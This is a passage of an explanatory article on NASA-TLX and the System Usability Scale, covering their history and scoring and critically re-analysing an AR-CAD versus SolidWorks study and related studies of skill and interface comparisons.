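# NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale for comparing AI assistant interfaces across skill levels

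## The two questionnaires and how they are scored

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) and the System Usability Scale (SUS) are short questionnaires that people fill in after using a system. In NASA-TLX, they rate how demanding the task was on six scales. In SUS, they rate how much they agree or disagree with ten statements about how usable the system seemed. Both give a score from 0 to 100, but a high NASA-TLX score means a heavy workload, while a high SUS score means the user found the system easy and satisfactory. Researchers in human-computer interaction use both to compare interfaces, now including AI assistants and tools for supervising AI systems.

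NASA-TLX in particular has become close to a default for measuring workload. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Lee and colleagues that counted 522 papers using it at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference, between 2006 and 2024. These were 5.41% of all CHI papers in that period, and the share was nearly 10% in 2024. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) found 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, and only two of them used anything other than NASA-TLX.

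Mental workload is roughly how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up, but researchers don't agree on a precise definition. One review that Babaei and colleagues cite collected 68. Perceived usability is how easy and satisfactory a system seems to its user, as distinct from how well the user performs with it. An engineer may like a design program and still find the work they do in it demanding. Three studies of web design by Longo and co-authors concluded that workload and usability are independent, though other researchers argue for a link. A study that reports only one of the two scores therefore leaves the other unknown.

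### How NASA built its workload scale

NASA-TLX comes from aviation research. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University published it in 1988, at the end of a three-year programme. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. On this definition, workload depends on the task's demands, the circumstances, and the skills, behaviour and perceptions of the person doing it, so a novice and an expert can accurately report different workloads for the same task.

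People who did the same task gave very different ratings, partly because they meant different things by "workload". Some took it to mean the difficulty of the task, and others the effort they had put in. Asking people for a definition would not have narrowed the term down, because when Hart and Staveland's group asked people in a wide range of occupations which of 19 factors amounted to workload, more than 60% accepted at least 14.

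In the 16 experiments that supplied data for the 1988 chapter, participants rated their overall workload after each task, along with nine possible components of it: task difficulty, time pressure, their own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and the type of activity. The experiments involved 247 people and produced 3,461 ratings on each scale. The tasks included memory and reaction-time tests, manual tracking, and flights in a motion-base aircraft simulator. One group of experiments used a simulation called POPCORN, in which the participant supervised a computer that carried out the work.

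Hart and Staveland wanted no more than six subscales so that an operator could rate them while working. They dropped fatigue and type of activity, which were only weakly related to overall workload in the data, and stress, which overlapped with nearly everything else. They merged mental and physical effort into one effort scale, a decision they called arbitrary, and split task difficulty into mental demand and physical demand. They could not test that split with the existing data, so they ran a validation study in which six men performed 13 tasks.

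The six new ratings together accounted for 86% of the variation in the men's ratings of overall workload. The fit is close, but it comes from six people and was measured against their own summary judgement. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that no objective standard of workload exists to check ratings against. The nearest substitute was performance. Between the easiest and hardest versions of POPCORN, average scores fell from 700 to 200 while average workload ratings rose from 47 to 73.

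The early development of NASA-TLX looks limited by today's standards. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires, credits NASA's 1986 description of the scale with 5 of 13 recommended development steps. It lists factor analysis and a reliability figure among the missing ones. The 1988 chapter does supply some evidence of reliability. When people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, their new ratings correlated at 0.83 with their first ones.

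### The six subscales and the two totals

The table lists the question for each subscale. The last two columns give an invented example of an engineer who has just revised a drawing with help from an AI assistant.

| Subscale | What the person judges | Ends of the scale, 0 to 100 | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering, searching or deciding the task took | Low to high | 70 | 5 |
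| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | Low to high | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | Low to high | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How successful they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor | 25 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do as well as they did | Low to high | 60 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated, insecure or stressed they felt, as against content and relaxed | Low to high | 40 | 2 |

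The weights come from a second step. The engineer sees the names of the subscales two at a time, in all 15 possible pairs, and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. A subscale's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The original score is the weighted average:

Weighted TLX = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

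= (5 × 70 + 0 × 5 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 25 + 4 × 60 + 2 × 40) ÷ 15 = 800 ÷ 15 = 53.3

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which goes by the name of raw TLX:

Raw TLX = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6 = 240 ÷ 6 = 40

Her weighted score is 53.3 and her raw score is 40, although both describe the same experience of the same task. Most of the gap comes from mental and physical demand, the top two rows of the table. Each counts for a sixth of the raw score, so her physical demand rating of 5 pulls that score down. In the weighted score, physical demand counts for nothing and mental demand counts for a third. This pattern will be typical of work at a screen. For someone who rates physical demand at zero, the highest possible raw score is about 83, however overwhelming the rest of the task is.

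People can misread the performance scale because it runs from good to poor, so a person who did well should mark a low number. Hart and Staveland chose this direction because better performance usually goes with lower workload, but they warned that people might reverse it, especially when giving ratings aloud. If the engineer marks 75 where she means 25, her raw score rises from 40 to 48.3. The size of the error depends on how well the person thinks she did. Marking 95 instead of 5 adds 15 points, while a mark in the middle adds none. If experts are more confident in their results than novices, the same mistake will inflate the experts' workload scores more.

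Some researchers guard against this on the form. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reminds clinicians to note the direction of the scale, and *Just Like This* (2026), a study of graphics interfaces, labels the two ends "perfect" and "failed". Other forms are less clear. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), on robots that help people with dementia manage their medicines, uses ratings from 1 (low) to 10 (high) and converts the average to the usual range by subtracting 1, dividing by 9 and multiplying by 100. One of the six questions asks how successful the person was, so the formula, applied as written, counts greater success as higher workload unless that item is reversed first.

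Variants like these are common. Babaei and colleagues found modified scales in 14 of the 75 CHI papers they read closely, and they report that NASA has put inconsistent versions of the questionnaire on its own website. Some of those papers used 7 or 10 points per scale instead of the standard 21, and a few added subscales such as annoyance. *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor's University of Virginia thesis on the design of the rating scales, lists the lack of a standard design and inconsistent rounding among the standing criticisms of NASA-TLX. The medium also affects ratings a little. In a test by Hart and Staveland, ratings were about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, though the pattern across tasks stayed the same.

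### The dispute over weighting

Hart and Staveland added the weights because people mean different things by workload. In the data from the 16 experiments, weighted scores varied about 20% less from person to person than a single rating of overall workload did, and a plain average of the components fell in between. Those weights reflected each person's view of workload in general, before any task, and did little to make the score more sensitive to changes in the task. For the final questionnaire, Hart and Staveland therefore tied the weights to the specific task. In the validation study, the score with these new weights was more sensitive to changes in task difficulty than the overall rating was.

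That comparison leaves out raw TLX, the simpler alternative, which is the plain average of the same six ratings. In a 1991 analysis that Babaei and colleagues rely on, Nygren argued that the gain in consistency had come from averaging and that the weights had contributed nothing. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart's 2006 survey of 550 studies, found 29 that compared the two scores. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others, "so it seems you can take your pick". The same article describes participants choosing their weights at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload, which is close to the procedure that the 1988 chapter had tried and found inadequate. A paper that reports "weighted TLX" may therefore have used either that procedure or the one the chapter adopted.

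Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, object to how the paired comparisons produce weights. A person cannot directly say that two subscales mattered equally. Anyone who chooses consistently gets the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, so the top subscale receives a third of the total weight whether it mattered slightly or vastly more than the next one. The engineer in the example has three weights of 2 only because her choices were inconsistent. She chose temporal demand over performance, performance over frustration, and frustration over temporal demand. Virtanen and colleagues would keep weighting but obtain the weights by other methods, which they tried on data from simulated air combat.

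Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) also defend the full procedure in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*. They had people read a chart, rate that task with one of several versions of NASA-TLX, and then rate the work of filling in the questionnaire. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the raw version, and median frustration with it was 70, against 40. For the people who did the full version, the same ratings gave a score of 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo take this difference as a sign that the weights carry information that the raw score leaves out. Only 20 people completed the study, seven of them with the full version, so the figures are only suggestive. The difference between the two scores also can't show which is the better measure of workload, but it does show that weighted scores from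 one paper should not be compared with raw scores from another.

The weights also complicate comparisons across skill levels, because a weighted difference between novices and experts can come from the ratings, the weights or both. Suppose a second engineer gives the same ratings as in the table, but picks temporal demand most often, followed by performance, frustration, effort, mental demand and physical demand. Her weighted score is 40.7, almost 13 points below her colleague's. Weights may well shift with skill in this way. Hart and Staveland noticed that frustration became a less important source of workload when training improved people's performance. The raw score avoids this problem by leaving out the weights. A researcher who wants to know what novices and experts each find taxing can still collect the weights and report them separately.

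Most of the field has settled on raw TLX. Kuo and colleagues call it common practice now, and Babaei and colleagues recommend it despite their many doubts about the questionnaire. Papers often don't specify which version they used. Of the 75 papers that Babaei and colleagues read, 14 named the raw version, two named the weighted one, and most of the rest did not give enough detail to tell.

### The System Usability Scale

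John Brooke wrote SUS at the computer maker Digital Equipment as a quick way to find out how people perceived the systems they were working on. He started with 50 candidate statements, had 20 people rate two systems on all of them, and kept ten. In 1986 he gave the questionnaire away to colleagues elsewhere. He recalls in *SUS: A Retrospective* that he did this partly because, if other organisations used it, his company would have something to compare its own systems with.

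People answer each statement on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the two kinds need opposite scoring. An odd statement earns its answer minus 1, and an even statement earns 5 minus its answer. Either way a statement contributes between 0 and 4 points, and the factor of 2.5 stretches the maximum of 40 to 100:

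SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (odd answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even answers)]

Here are the ten statements in paraphrase, with the engineer's invented answers about her AI assistant.

| | Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to use this often | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | I would need a technical person's help to use it | 1 | 4 |
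| 5 | Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | There is too much inconsistency in it | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it very quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | I felt confident using it | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | I had to learn a lot before I could get going | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 28, so the SUS score is 2.5 × 28 = 70. The score is not a percentage, although it ranges from 0 to 100. A person who gives the same answer to all ten statements gets 50, because each pair of favourable and unfavourable statements then yields 4 points. Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement without reading therefore gets the same score as someone who has no opinion and ticks the midpoint each time.

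Answers to several of the statements depend on the user's skill as much as on the system. Statements 4, 9 and 10 are about needing help, feeling confident and having had to learn, so a person's answers may change over months while the software stays the same. Answering statement 7 requires a guess about other people, which a long-standing user may be badly placed to make. Measuring how far experience affects the total score requires data, such as the ratings of geoscience software discussed later.

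In *SUS*, the chapter that introduced the questionnaire, Brooke writes that usability exists only relative to a context, so it cannot be measured absolutely. He offered SUS as a "quick and dirty" measure for industry, where evaluations had to be cheap. According to George Mason's HRI Scale Database entry, *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), the chapter reports no test of validity.

### What counts as a high score

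Researchers usually compare a score with an average from earlier studies. The NASA-TLX average is about 42, according to Hertzum's 2021 review of 556 papers, and the figure customarily used for SUS is about 68. The engineer's SUS score of 70 is slightly above average, but moving any one of her answers a single step in the unfavourable direction would lower it to 67.5, just below average. Her workload is below average by the raw NASA-TLX score but well above average by the weighted score.

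The averages also conceal wide variation. Babaei and colleagues report that Hertzum's figure varied with the application, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory. Grier's earlier review of 237 papers found overall scores from 6.21 to 88.5, depending on the type of task and the operators' expertise and stress. Participants in two of Grier's samples only had to wait, yet they averaged 12.0 and 14.8. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Hart thought in 2006 that a "redline" valid across different tasks was a long way off, and Kuo and colleagues still know of none.

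Ratios between scores mean little either. A score of 80 does not necessarily represent a third more workload than a score of 60, because work by Estes that Babaei and colleagues discuss suggests that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in load. Hart and Staveland doubted from the start that ratings of different kinds of task could be compared in absolute terms. Babaei and colleagues' own text-entry experiment indicates that NASA-TLX can even miss a difference in difficulty within one kind of task. The averages are useful for noticing that a result is unusual, but judging whether one interface is better than another requires a comparison within a single study, with the same tasks and the same version of the questionnaire.

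### Skill, interfaces and comparisons

In such a study, "skill" can mean either domain skill or tool familiarity. Domain skill is competence in the work itself, such as engineering design or programming. Tool familiarity is experience with the interface that people are rating. A senior programmer who opens an AI coding assistant for the first time has plenty of domain skill but no tool familiarity, while a student who has used the assistant daily for a year may know it well but have little domain skill. A study that sorts people into "novices" and "experts" needs to specify which kind of skill it used, because clumsy menus mainly cause trouble for people new to the tool, while people new to the field have more trouble with subtle errors in the output.

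Domain skill may have affected the workload ratings in the original NASA data. The flight simulations seemed to be the most demanding tasks in the collection, yet the ratings for most workload components were close to the overall average and varied less than in any other group of experiments. Hart and Staveland suggested that the variation was low because all the participants were instrument-rated pilots, familiar with the kind of task. No novices flew the same missions, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

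Interfaces to AI systems can also be divided into control interfaces and oversight interfaces. A control interface lets a person direct or adjust what an automated system does, like the screen an operator uses to send a group of robots to a new area. An oversight interface lets a person check what an AI system does and correct or stop it, like a page on which a tutor reads an AI's draft reply before a student receives it. One product can contain both. A low workload score on a control interface is welcome if the work gets done, but on an oversight interface it may mean that checking was easy or that the person hardly checked. Oversight can also be demanding. Hart points to research on vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare events. These tasks look undemanding, but boredom can push the workload very high.

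Finally, a comparison can be within-person, where each person uses and rates every interface, or between-group, where different people rate different interfaces or conditions. The NASA data support the within-person design where it is possible, since people disagreed widely about the absolute workload of a task but ranked tasks quite consistently. In this design, though, the first interface affects how people rate the second, and people stretch or squeeze their use of the scale to fit the range of experiences in the session. Researchers can vary the order from person to person, and can show participants examples of easy and hard tasks beforehand so that everyone starts from similar reference points.

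Comparisons between skill levels are usually between different groups of people, even when everyone rates both interfaces, because comparing the same people at different skill levels would mean following them for months as they learn. Suppose novices rate the workload of an old interface at 60 and a new one at 45, while experts rate them at 40 and 38. The gap between 60 and 40 may reflect a real difference in strain or only a difference in how the two groups use the scale. The difference between a drop of 15 and a drop of 2 is better evidence, because each person serves as their own baseline. Statisticians call this a skill-by-interface interaction, meaning that the change of interface affects one skill group more than the other. Even this evidence needs some caution, because the experts started lower and had less room to fall, and the scale's steps are probably not equal.

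## Augmented-reality and desktop design software rated by the same twenty people

Talha, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2025), in *Lowering Barriers to CAD Adoption*, had twenty people build simple models in two computer-aided design (CAD) programs and rate both. The programs were SolidWorks, a professional desktop package, and AR-CAD, the researchers' own prototype for the Meta Quest 3, an augmented-reality headset that places virtual shapes in a live view of the room. The participants ranged from people who had never used design software to self-rated experts, so the study is well suited to looking for a skill-by-interface interaction. But the sample is small, and much of what the scores seem to show about novices and experts depends on a handful of people.

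### The programs, the tasks and the participants

In AR-CAD, users place a cube, sphere or cylinder in the room with hand-held controllers and stretch it to size. They can also plot points in the air and have the program wrap a surface around those points. The prototype does not let them enter exact dimensions. In SolidWorks, users usually draw a flat profile with a mouse, give it exact measurements and extrude it into a solid.

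The first task was to make one simple shape of any size. Participants who managed it went on to a second task, designing any structure that would connect two tables in the room. SolidWorks users had to measure the gap with a tape and type in the distance. AR-CAD users discovered they could skip the measuring and adjust the structure by hand until it fitted. The second task suited the headset because the gap was in front of the participants and nothing had to be exact. A task that required tight tolerances might well have favoured SolidWorks.

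Each task had a limit of 10 to 15 minutes. Ten randomly chosen people started with SolidWorks and ten with AR-CAD, so that any advantage of going second would apply equally to both. After finishing with one program, each person filled in SUS and NASA-TLX for it, then moved on to the other. They rated the six TLX subscales from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the unweighted average, so the scores are raw TLX on a shorter scale.

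The participants were students and staff at the University of Alberta, 17 men and three women. Ten rated their CAD skill at 7 or more out of 10, and the researchers counted them as experts. Six rated it from 4 to 6, one rated it below 4, and three had no CAD experience. Nine had tried virtual or augmented reality, mostly in games or short demonstrations, but nobody had used a CAD tool in augmented reality.

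### What a sample of twenty could detect

| Measure | AR-CAD | SolidWorks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished both tasks | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Above 0.05 |
| Mean total time | 8.06 minutes | 7.85 minutes | 0.89 |
| Mean SUS score | 64.4 | 58.5 | 0.41 |
| Mean raw TLX, 0 to 10 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 0.561 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The p-value of 0.41 for SUS means that if people in general rated the two programs equally, a gap of 5.9 points or more would occur by chance in about 41% of samples like this one. This doesn't show that the programs are equally usable. The p-value of 0.89 doesn't show that the tasks took equally long either, although Talha and colleagues call the times "statistically equivalent". A claim of equivalence depends on how large a difference the study could have missed, which can be calculated from the published figures.

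The test statistic for SUS is 0.849 (a misprint labels it p instead of t). It equals the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 20 individual differences divided by the square root of 20:

0.849 = 5.9 ÷ (SD ÷ √20), so SD ≈ 31

A 95% confidence interval for the true average difference is then:

5.9 ± 2.09 × (31 ÷ √20) = roughly −9 to +20

So the data are compatible with AR-CAD being 20 points better than SolidWorks, which would be a very large advantage, and also with its being 9 points worse. If the true gap is 5.9 points, a study would need about 220 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

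(1.96 + 0.84)² × (31 ÷ 5.9)² ≈ 220

With 20 people, only a gap of about 20 points would have had that chance. For workload, the same calculation gives an interval from 1.3 points lower in AR-CAD to 0.7 points higher on the 0-to-10 scale, and a required sample of about 450. For time, the interval runs from about three minutes faster to three minutes slower, on work that took eight minutes on average.

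A standard deviation of 31 is surprisingly large for within-person differences. The SUS scores had standard deviations of 20.8 for AR-CAD and 21.8 for SolidWorks, so the differences would have had a standard deviation of about 30 if people's ratings of the two programs had been completely unrelated. Subtracting one score from the other should have made the spread smaller than that by removing differences in how generously people rate. It didn't, perhaps because some people strongly preferred one program and others strongly preferred the other. Novices and experts could have preferred different programs, or people could have had strong personal tastes unrelated to skill.

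In *Particle Selection in Virtual Reality*, Keren-Gil, Gain and colleagues (2026) had 34 people pick out 90 marked galaxies from a three-dimensional catalogue of 16,816, once with a virtual-reality headset and once on a desktop computer. The headset scored 84.6 on SUS and the desktop program 54.0, a gap large enough to detect easily even with a small sample. Accuracy was 91.6% with the headset and 93.1% on the desktop, which was not a significant difference. The researchers calculated that they would have needed roughly 360 people to detect a gap that small, so they concluded only that there was no medium or large difference in accuracy. The CAD study had only 20 people, so its null results can rule out only even larger differences.

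The completion counts look like better evidence for AR-CAD, though they aren't conclusive either. The relevant test considers only people who finished both tasks in one program but not in the other. In the best case for AR-CAD, there were four such people and all of them did better in the headset, which gives p = 0.125. Talha and colleagues also count individual tasks, with 39 of 40 completed in AR-CAD and 31 of 40 in SolidWorks. This difference looks larger because someone who failed the first task never got to try the second, so one failure counted as two. Four people account for eight of the nine tasks not completed in SolidWorks.

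### Three novices and one expert

The three people with no CAD experience gave AR-CAD an average SUS score of 65 and SolidWorks 47, a gap three times as large as in the whole sample. More than three-quarters of that gap comes from one woman, P17, who gave AR-CAD 67.5 and SolidWorks 25. She built the bridge in AR-CAD, but in SolidWorks she searched the menus for eight minutes without producing the right model, then stopped in frustration. Judging from the averages, the other two novices rated AR-CAD only about 6 points higher than SolidWorks, close to the gap in the whole sample.

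One of those two, P3, gave SolidWorks 77.5 after failing the tasks in it, well above the usual SUS average of 68. Talha and colleagues suggest that P3 may have been rating how good the program would be for someone who knew how to use it. P3 also described SolidWorks as mentally taxing, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the high score did not come from an easy session. If the explanation is right, P3 and P17 used the same ten statements to rate different things. With only three novices in the group, P3's score had a large effect on their average. If P3 had given SolidWorks 25, as P17 did, the average would have been about 29 instead of 47.

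The third novice, P15, found SolidWorks so cluttered that he gave up after 12 seconds. The published averages imply that he scored it at about 40. SUS asks whether a system's functions fit together well and whether it is inconsistent, and nobody can know that after 12 seconds. His score is a first impression, while the ratings by people who built a bridge in SolidWorks describe using it. (The paper is inconsistent about how the novices fared. In one place two of the three fail in SolidWorks, but the accounts of individuals have all three failing.)

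An expert, P16, gave SolidWorks 85 and AR-CAD 28, despite completing the tasks in AR-CAD. P16 found AR-CAD too limited and missed the detailed control of SolidWorks. This 57-point difference is larger than P17's, which favored AR-CAD. Without P16, AR-CAD's average lead would grow from 5.9 points to 9.2, and without P17 it would shrink to 4.0. Like P3, who failed but gave a high score, P16 shows how far perceived usability can differ from performance.

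Some experts rated the software differently from P16. Many experienced participants gave SolidWorks between 70 and 85, and those who had a good experience with AR-CAD rated it about as highly. Twelve of the 20 participants gave AR-CAD the higher SUS score, six gave SolidWorks the higher score, and two rated them about equally. Only ten participants were not experts, so at least two of the twelve who rated AR-CAD higher were experts. Talha and colleagues don't report an average for the ten experts or a test for a skill-by-interface interaction, though with only three novices such a test would have been unlikely to detect one.

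The overall average also depends on how many of the participants were novices. AR-CAD's lead was about 18 points among the three novices and a little under 4 among the other 17 participants. If half the participants had been novices and each group's lead had stayed the same, the overall lead would have been about 11 points.

The order of the programs may also have affected the novices' ratings, since a novice who has just given up on SolidWorks may rate the next program more generously. Alternating the order spreads this effect over both programs across all 20 people, but three novices can't be split evenly between two orders. The researchers found that order had no effect on the times, but they don't report checking whether it affected the scores on either questionnaire.

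### Experts in CAD, beginners in AR-CAD

Most of the experts already knew SolidWorks or a similar program, but AR-CAD was new to all of them. They therefore had both domain skill and tool familiarity when rating SolidWorks, but only domain skill when rating AR-CAD. The novices had neither domain skill nor familiarity with either program. Because nobody in the study was practised in AR-CAD, the scores can't separate the experts' opinions of its design from their reactions to an unfamiliar tool.

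P16's complaint about missing controls is about the design, since practice can't add a missing feature. But P2, another expert, needed 6.9 minutes in SolidWorks and 12 in AR-CAD, partly because he was getting used to the headset and trying out extra features. That gap would probably shrink with practice. Talha and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the experts were less open to learning a new tool after years of training on the old one. They did not measure openness, and an expert who is reluctant to change would give the same low score as one who is right that the tool lacks something essential.

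Training was also unequal. Everyone watched a three-minute video about the headset and its controllers, which the researchers had added after a pilot study. They describe no equivalent for SolidWorks. The lack of a SolidWorks video made little difference to people who already knew how to draw a profile and extrude it, but it could have mattered a lot to beginners. P12, who had done some two-dimensional drafting, got stuck on that step and gave up. A short video might have been enough to get him past it.

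*MiXR* (2026), a study of 3D modelling in mixed reality, addresses parts of this problem. Its 12 participants had a ten-minute tutorial that covered both conditions, using a practice object that did not appear in the real tasks. They also rated their experience with 3D modelling, headsets and AI generation tools separately, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.2, 2.4 and 4.2, so a single label such as "novice" would have hidden that they knew AI tools better than headsets. But all 12 were novices in modelling, so the study cannot compare them with experts.

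*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) measures experience by the number of previous uses instead of a self-rating. Participants assisted in a simulated knee operation, once with a paper manual and once with instructions in augmented reality. The less experienced staff benefited most from the augmented-reality instructions, with a turning point between four and six previous uses. A count is easier to interpret than a self-rating of 7 out of 10 because it refers to something specific the person has done. If a few uses are enough to change which interface works better, we can't infer much from one session with AR-CAD about how experts would rate it after a month.

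Keren-Gil and colleagues avoided much of the familiarity problem by writing their own desktop program with the same graphics as the headset version, so nobody could have had years of practice with either. However, their desktop program is, as they acknowledge, a deliberately plain baseline, and smarter selection tools for the desktop already exist. The training was also uneven, because everyone got 15 minutes of practice in virtual reality but only a tutorial video for the desktop test. A researcher who wants to know whether professionals should switch has to compare the new tool with the software those professionals already use, and account for their experience with it.

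### Opposite changes in the workload subscales

In the CAD study, participants rated physical demand higher in AR-CAD, where they wore a headset and had to hold up their arms, than in SolidWorks, where they sat at a desk. Mental demand and frustration were often higher in SolidWorks, especially among people who got stuck. Raw TLX weights the subscales equally, so if mental demand falls by 2 points and physical demand rises by 2, the average stays the same. The small difference between 3.09 and 3.38 may therefore reflect larger subscale differences that partly cancelled out.

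Talha and colleagues test only the overall score, so it isn't clear how much the changes in the subscales cancelled each other out. Keren-Gil and colleagues report every subscale in their galaxy study. The last column of this table divides each subscale's change by six to show its effect on the average.

| Subscale, 0 to 100 | Desktop | Headset | Change | Effect on raw TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
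| Mental demand | 48.7 | 35.7 | −13.0 | −2.2 |
| Physical demand | 20.0 | 26.5 | +6.5 | +1.1 |
| Temporal demand | 32.2 | 13.1 | −19.1 | −3.2 |
| Performance | 28.1 | 13.1 | −15.0 | −2.5 |
| Effort | 45.1 | 26.3 | −18.8 | −3.1 |
| Frustration | 34.0 | 7.8 | −26.2 | −4.4 |
| Raw TLX | 34.7 | 20.4 | −14.3 | |

The headset increased physical demand here as well, though not significantly (p = 0.098), and the other five ratings all fell. Physical demand offset only about 1 point of a 15-point drop. In the CAD study, the total differed by the equivalent of only 3 points out of 100, so a modest rise in physical demand could have hidden a worthwhile fall in mental demand. Physical and mental demand are separate problems for a designer, because a lighter headset might reduce arm fatigue but wouldn't help someone find the right command.

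Research on driving gives another reason to read the subscales separately, because a single average mixes task difficulty with the state in which the person arrived. In *Measuring mental workload with the NASA-TLX needs to examine each dimension*, Galy, Paxion and Berthelon (2017) tested 45 drivers with different amounts of experience on simple, moderate and complex routes in a simulator. Mental and temporal demand rose with route complexity. Frustration was higher among drivers who had felt tenser before they started, and effort depended partly on how alert they were. These relationships were mostly weak, with route complexity explaining 15% of the variation in mental demand and 6% in temporal demand.

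The performance subscale poses a particular problem when comparing novices with experts. Among drivers with more than five years' experience, those who hit more simulated pedestrians rated their own performance as worse, but there was no such relationship among new drivers. The evidence that the groups differed is only marginal (p = 0.08), but if the pattern is real, novices' performance ratings are a poor guide to how well they did.

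There may also be a scoring problem in the CAD study. Talha and colleagues had people rate performance from low to high, like the other subscales, whereas the standard form runs from good to poor. They then averaged all six ratings and don't mention reversing this one. They attribute the higher "performance demand" in AR-CAD to the program being new, but a high rating could mean that people thought they had done well.

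Suppose someone rates their performance at 8 after succeeding in AR-CAD and at 1 after failing in SolidWorks. These ratings add 1.17 points to AR-CAD's workload score relative to SolidWorks if they aren't reversed, and subtract 1.17 if they are. Reversing the ratings of three such people among the 20 would shift the average difference by 0.35 points, more than the reported gap of 0.29. The individual ratings would show whether the researchers left out the reversal. If they did, AR-CAD's real advantage in workload was probably larger than they report.

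### Completion times that include people who gave up

The average time in SolidWorks includes people who gave up before finishing, which makes the software look faster than it was. P15 gave up after 12 seconds, and a few others also quit early. Leaving out P15 alone raises the SolidWorks average from 7.85 minutes to 8.25, which is above AR-CAD's 8.06 for the full group, though a fair comparison would also remove his AR-CAD time. At the other extreme, P8, who had intermediate skill, spent more than 22 minutes in SolidWorks hunting for commands and only 9.5 minutes in AR-CAD.

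The AR-CAD times have a different flaw, because they include time some people spent playing with the features after they had finished. This raised the AR-CAD average, while early quitting lowered the average for the other program, so the times are "comparable" partly because of these two distortions. Talha and colleagues describe both problems and recommend more precise timing in future work.

A time limit can also make a slow interface look faster. In the galaxy study, 11 of the 34 people ran out of time on the desktop, compared with one in virtual reality, and each unfinished session counted as ten minutes, the maximum, in the average. Keren-Gil and colleagues found the headset 23% faster and note that the real gap was probably larger. Researchers can avoid this problem by first reporting how many people finished, then comparing times among those who finished with both interfaces. That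 comparison would exclude the novices who failed in SolidWorks, so the completion counts would still be needed.

### Claims in the abstract and conclusion

In the abstract, Talha and colleagues write that AR-CAD "slightly reduced cognitive load". The average was lower in this sample, but the test gave p = 0.561 and the interval includes a moderate increase. They also write that the novices' SUS scores showed AR-CAD to be "superior" for reducing barriers to CAD, but this claim rests on three people, one of whom accounted for most of the difference.

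In the conclusion, the researchers go further and write that AR-CAD could "substantially improve efficiency" and let people complete complex tasks faster with similar accuracy. In their results, however, the average AR-CAD session was slightly longer than the desktop one. They also had no precise measure of accuracy, because people solved the tasks in such different ways, so they relied on completion and time. The tasks were a simple shape and a bridge between two tables, which are much simpler than the complex parts that professional engineers design.

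Several people, including novices and people with a little experience, made no progress in SolidWorks but built what they wanted in AR-CAD after minimal instruction. What they built is the best evidence that AR-CAD helped them. The questionnaire scores add some detail about why, such as the frustration of searching through menus, but they are too few and too variable to show that novices in general find AR-CAD more usable or less demanding.

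The study is also not evidence that the questionnaires work for this kind of comparison, because Talha and colleagues used NASA-TLX and SUS to compare two programs and did not validate either questionnaire. Validation would mean checking, for example, whether workload ratings agree with another measure of workload and whether they rise when researchers make a task harder. Babaei and colleagues applied both checks to NASA-TLX, among other tests. Hart writes that anyone who redefines the subscales needs to test the new version before relying on it, and reversing the direction of the performance scale is arguably such a change.

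## Geoscience software rated by specialists with different amounts of experience

The experts in the CAD study had years of practice with desktop design software and none with AR-CAD, so their scores couldn't show how much experience with a product affects its rating. In *The Effect of Experience on System Usability Scale Ratings*, McLellan, Muddimer and Peres (2012) estimated this effect using SUS scores from 262 users of two professional products. People with extensive experience of a product scored it about 10 points higher than newcomers did, a larger gap than the 5.9 points between AR-CAD and SolidWorks. The cause of the gap is much less clear than its size, but there is some evidence that experienced users answer the questionnaire differently from newcomers.

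### Two oilfield products and three levels of experience

McLellan and Muddimer worked for the oilfield company Schlumberger, which in 2009 was testing new versions of two related geoscience products, one web-based and one for the desktop. One product had 190 raters and the other had 72. Before trying the new version, each user said whether they had never used the software or had limited or extensive experience with it. They then had some training and used the product for a week or much longer before filling in SUS. Even the "never" group had therefore used the software for at least a week when they rated it, so the gap isn't due to first impressions.

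The three bands measure familiarity with the tool. The researchers did not measure domain skill, but people who have used a geoscience product for years have probably also worked in the field longer, so some of the effect could come from domain skill.

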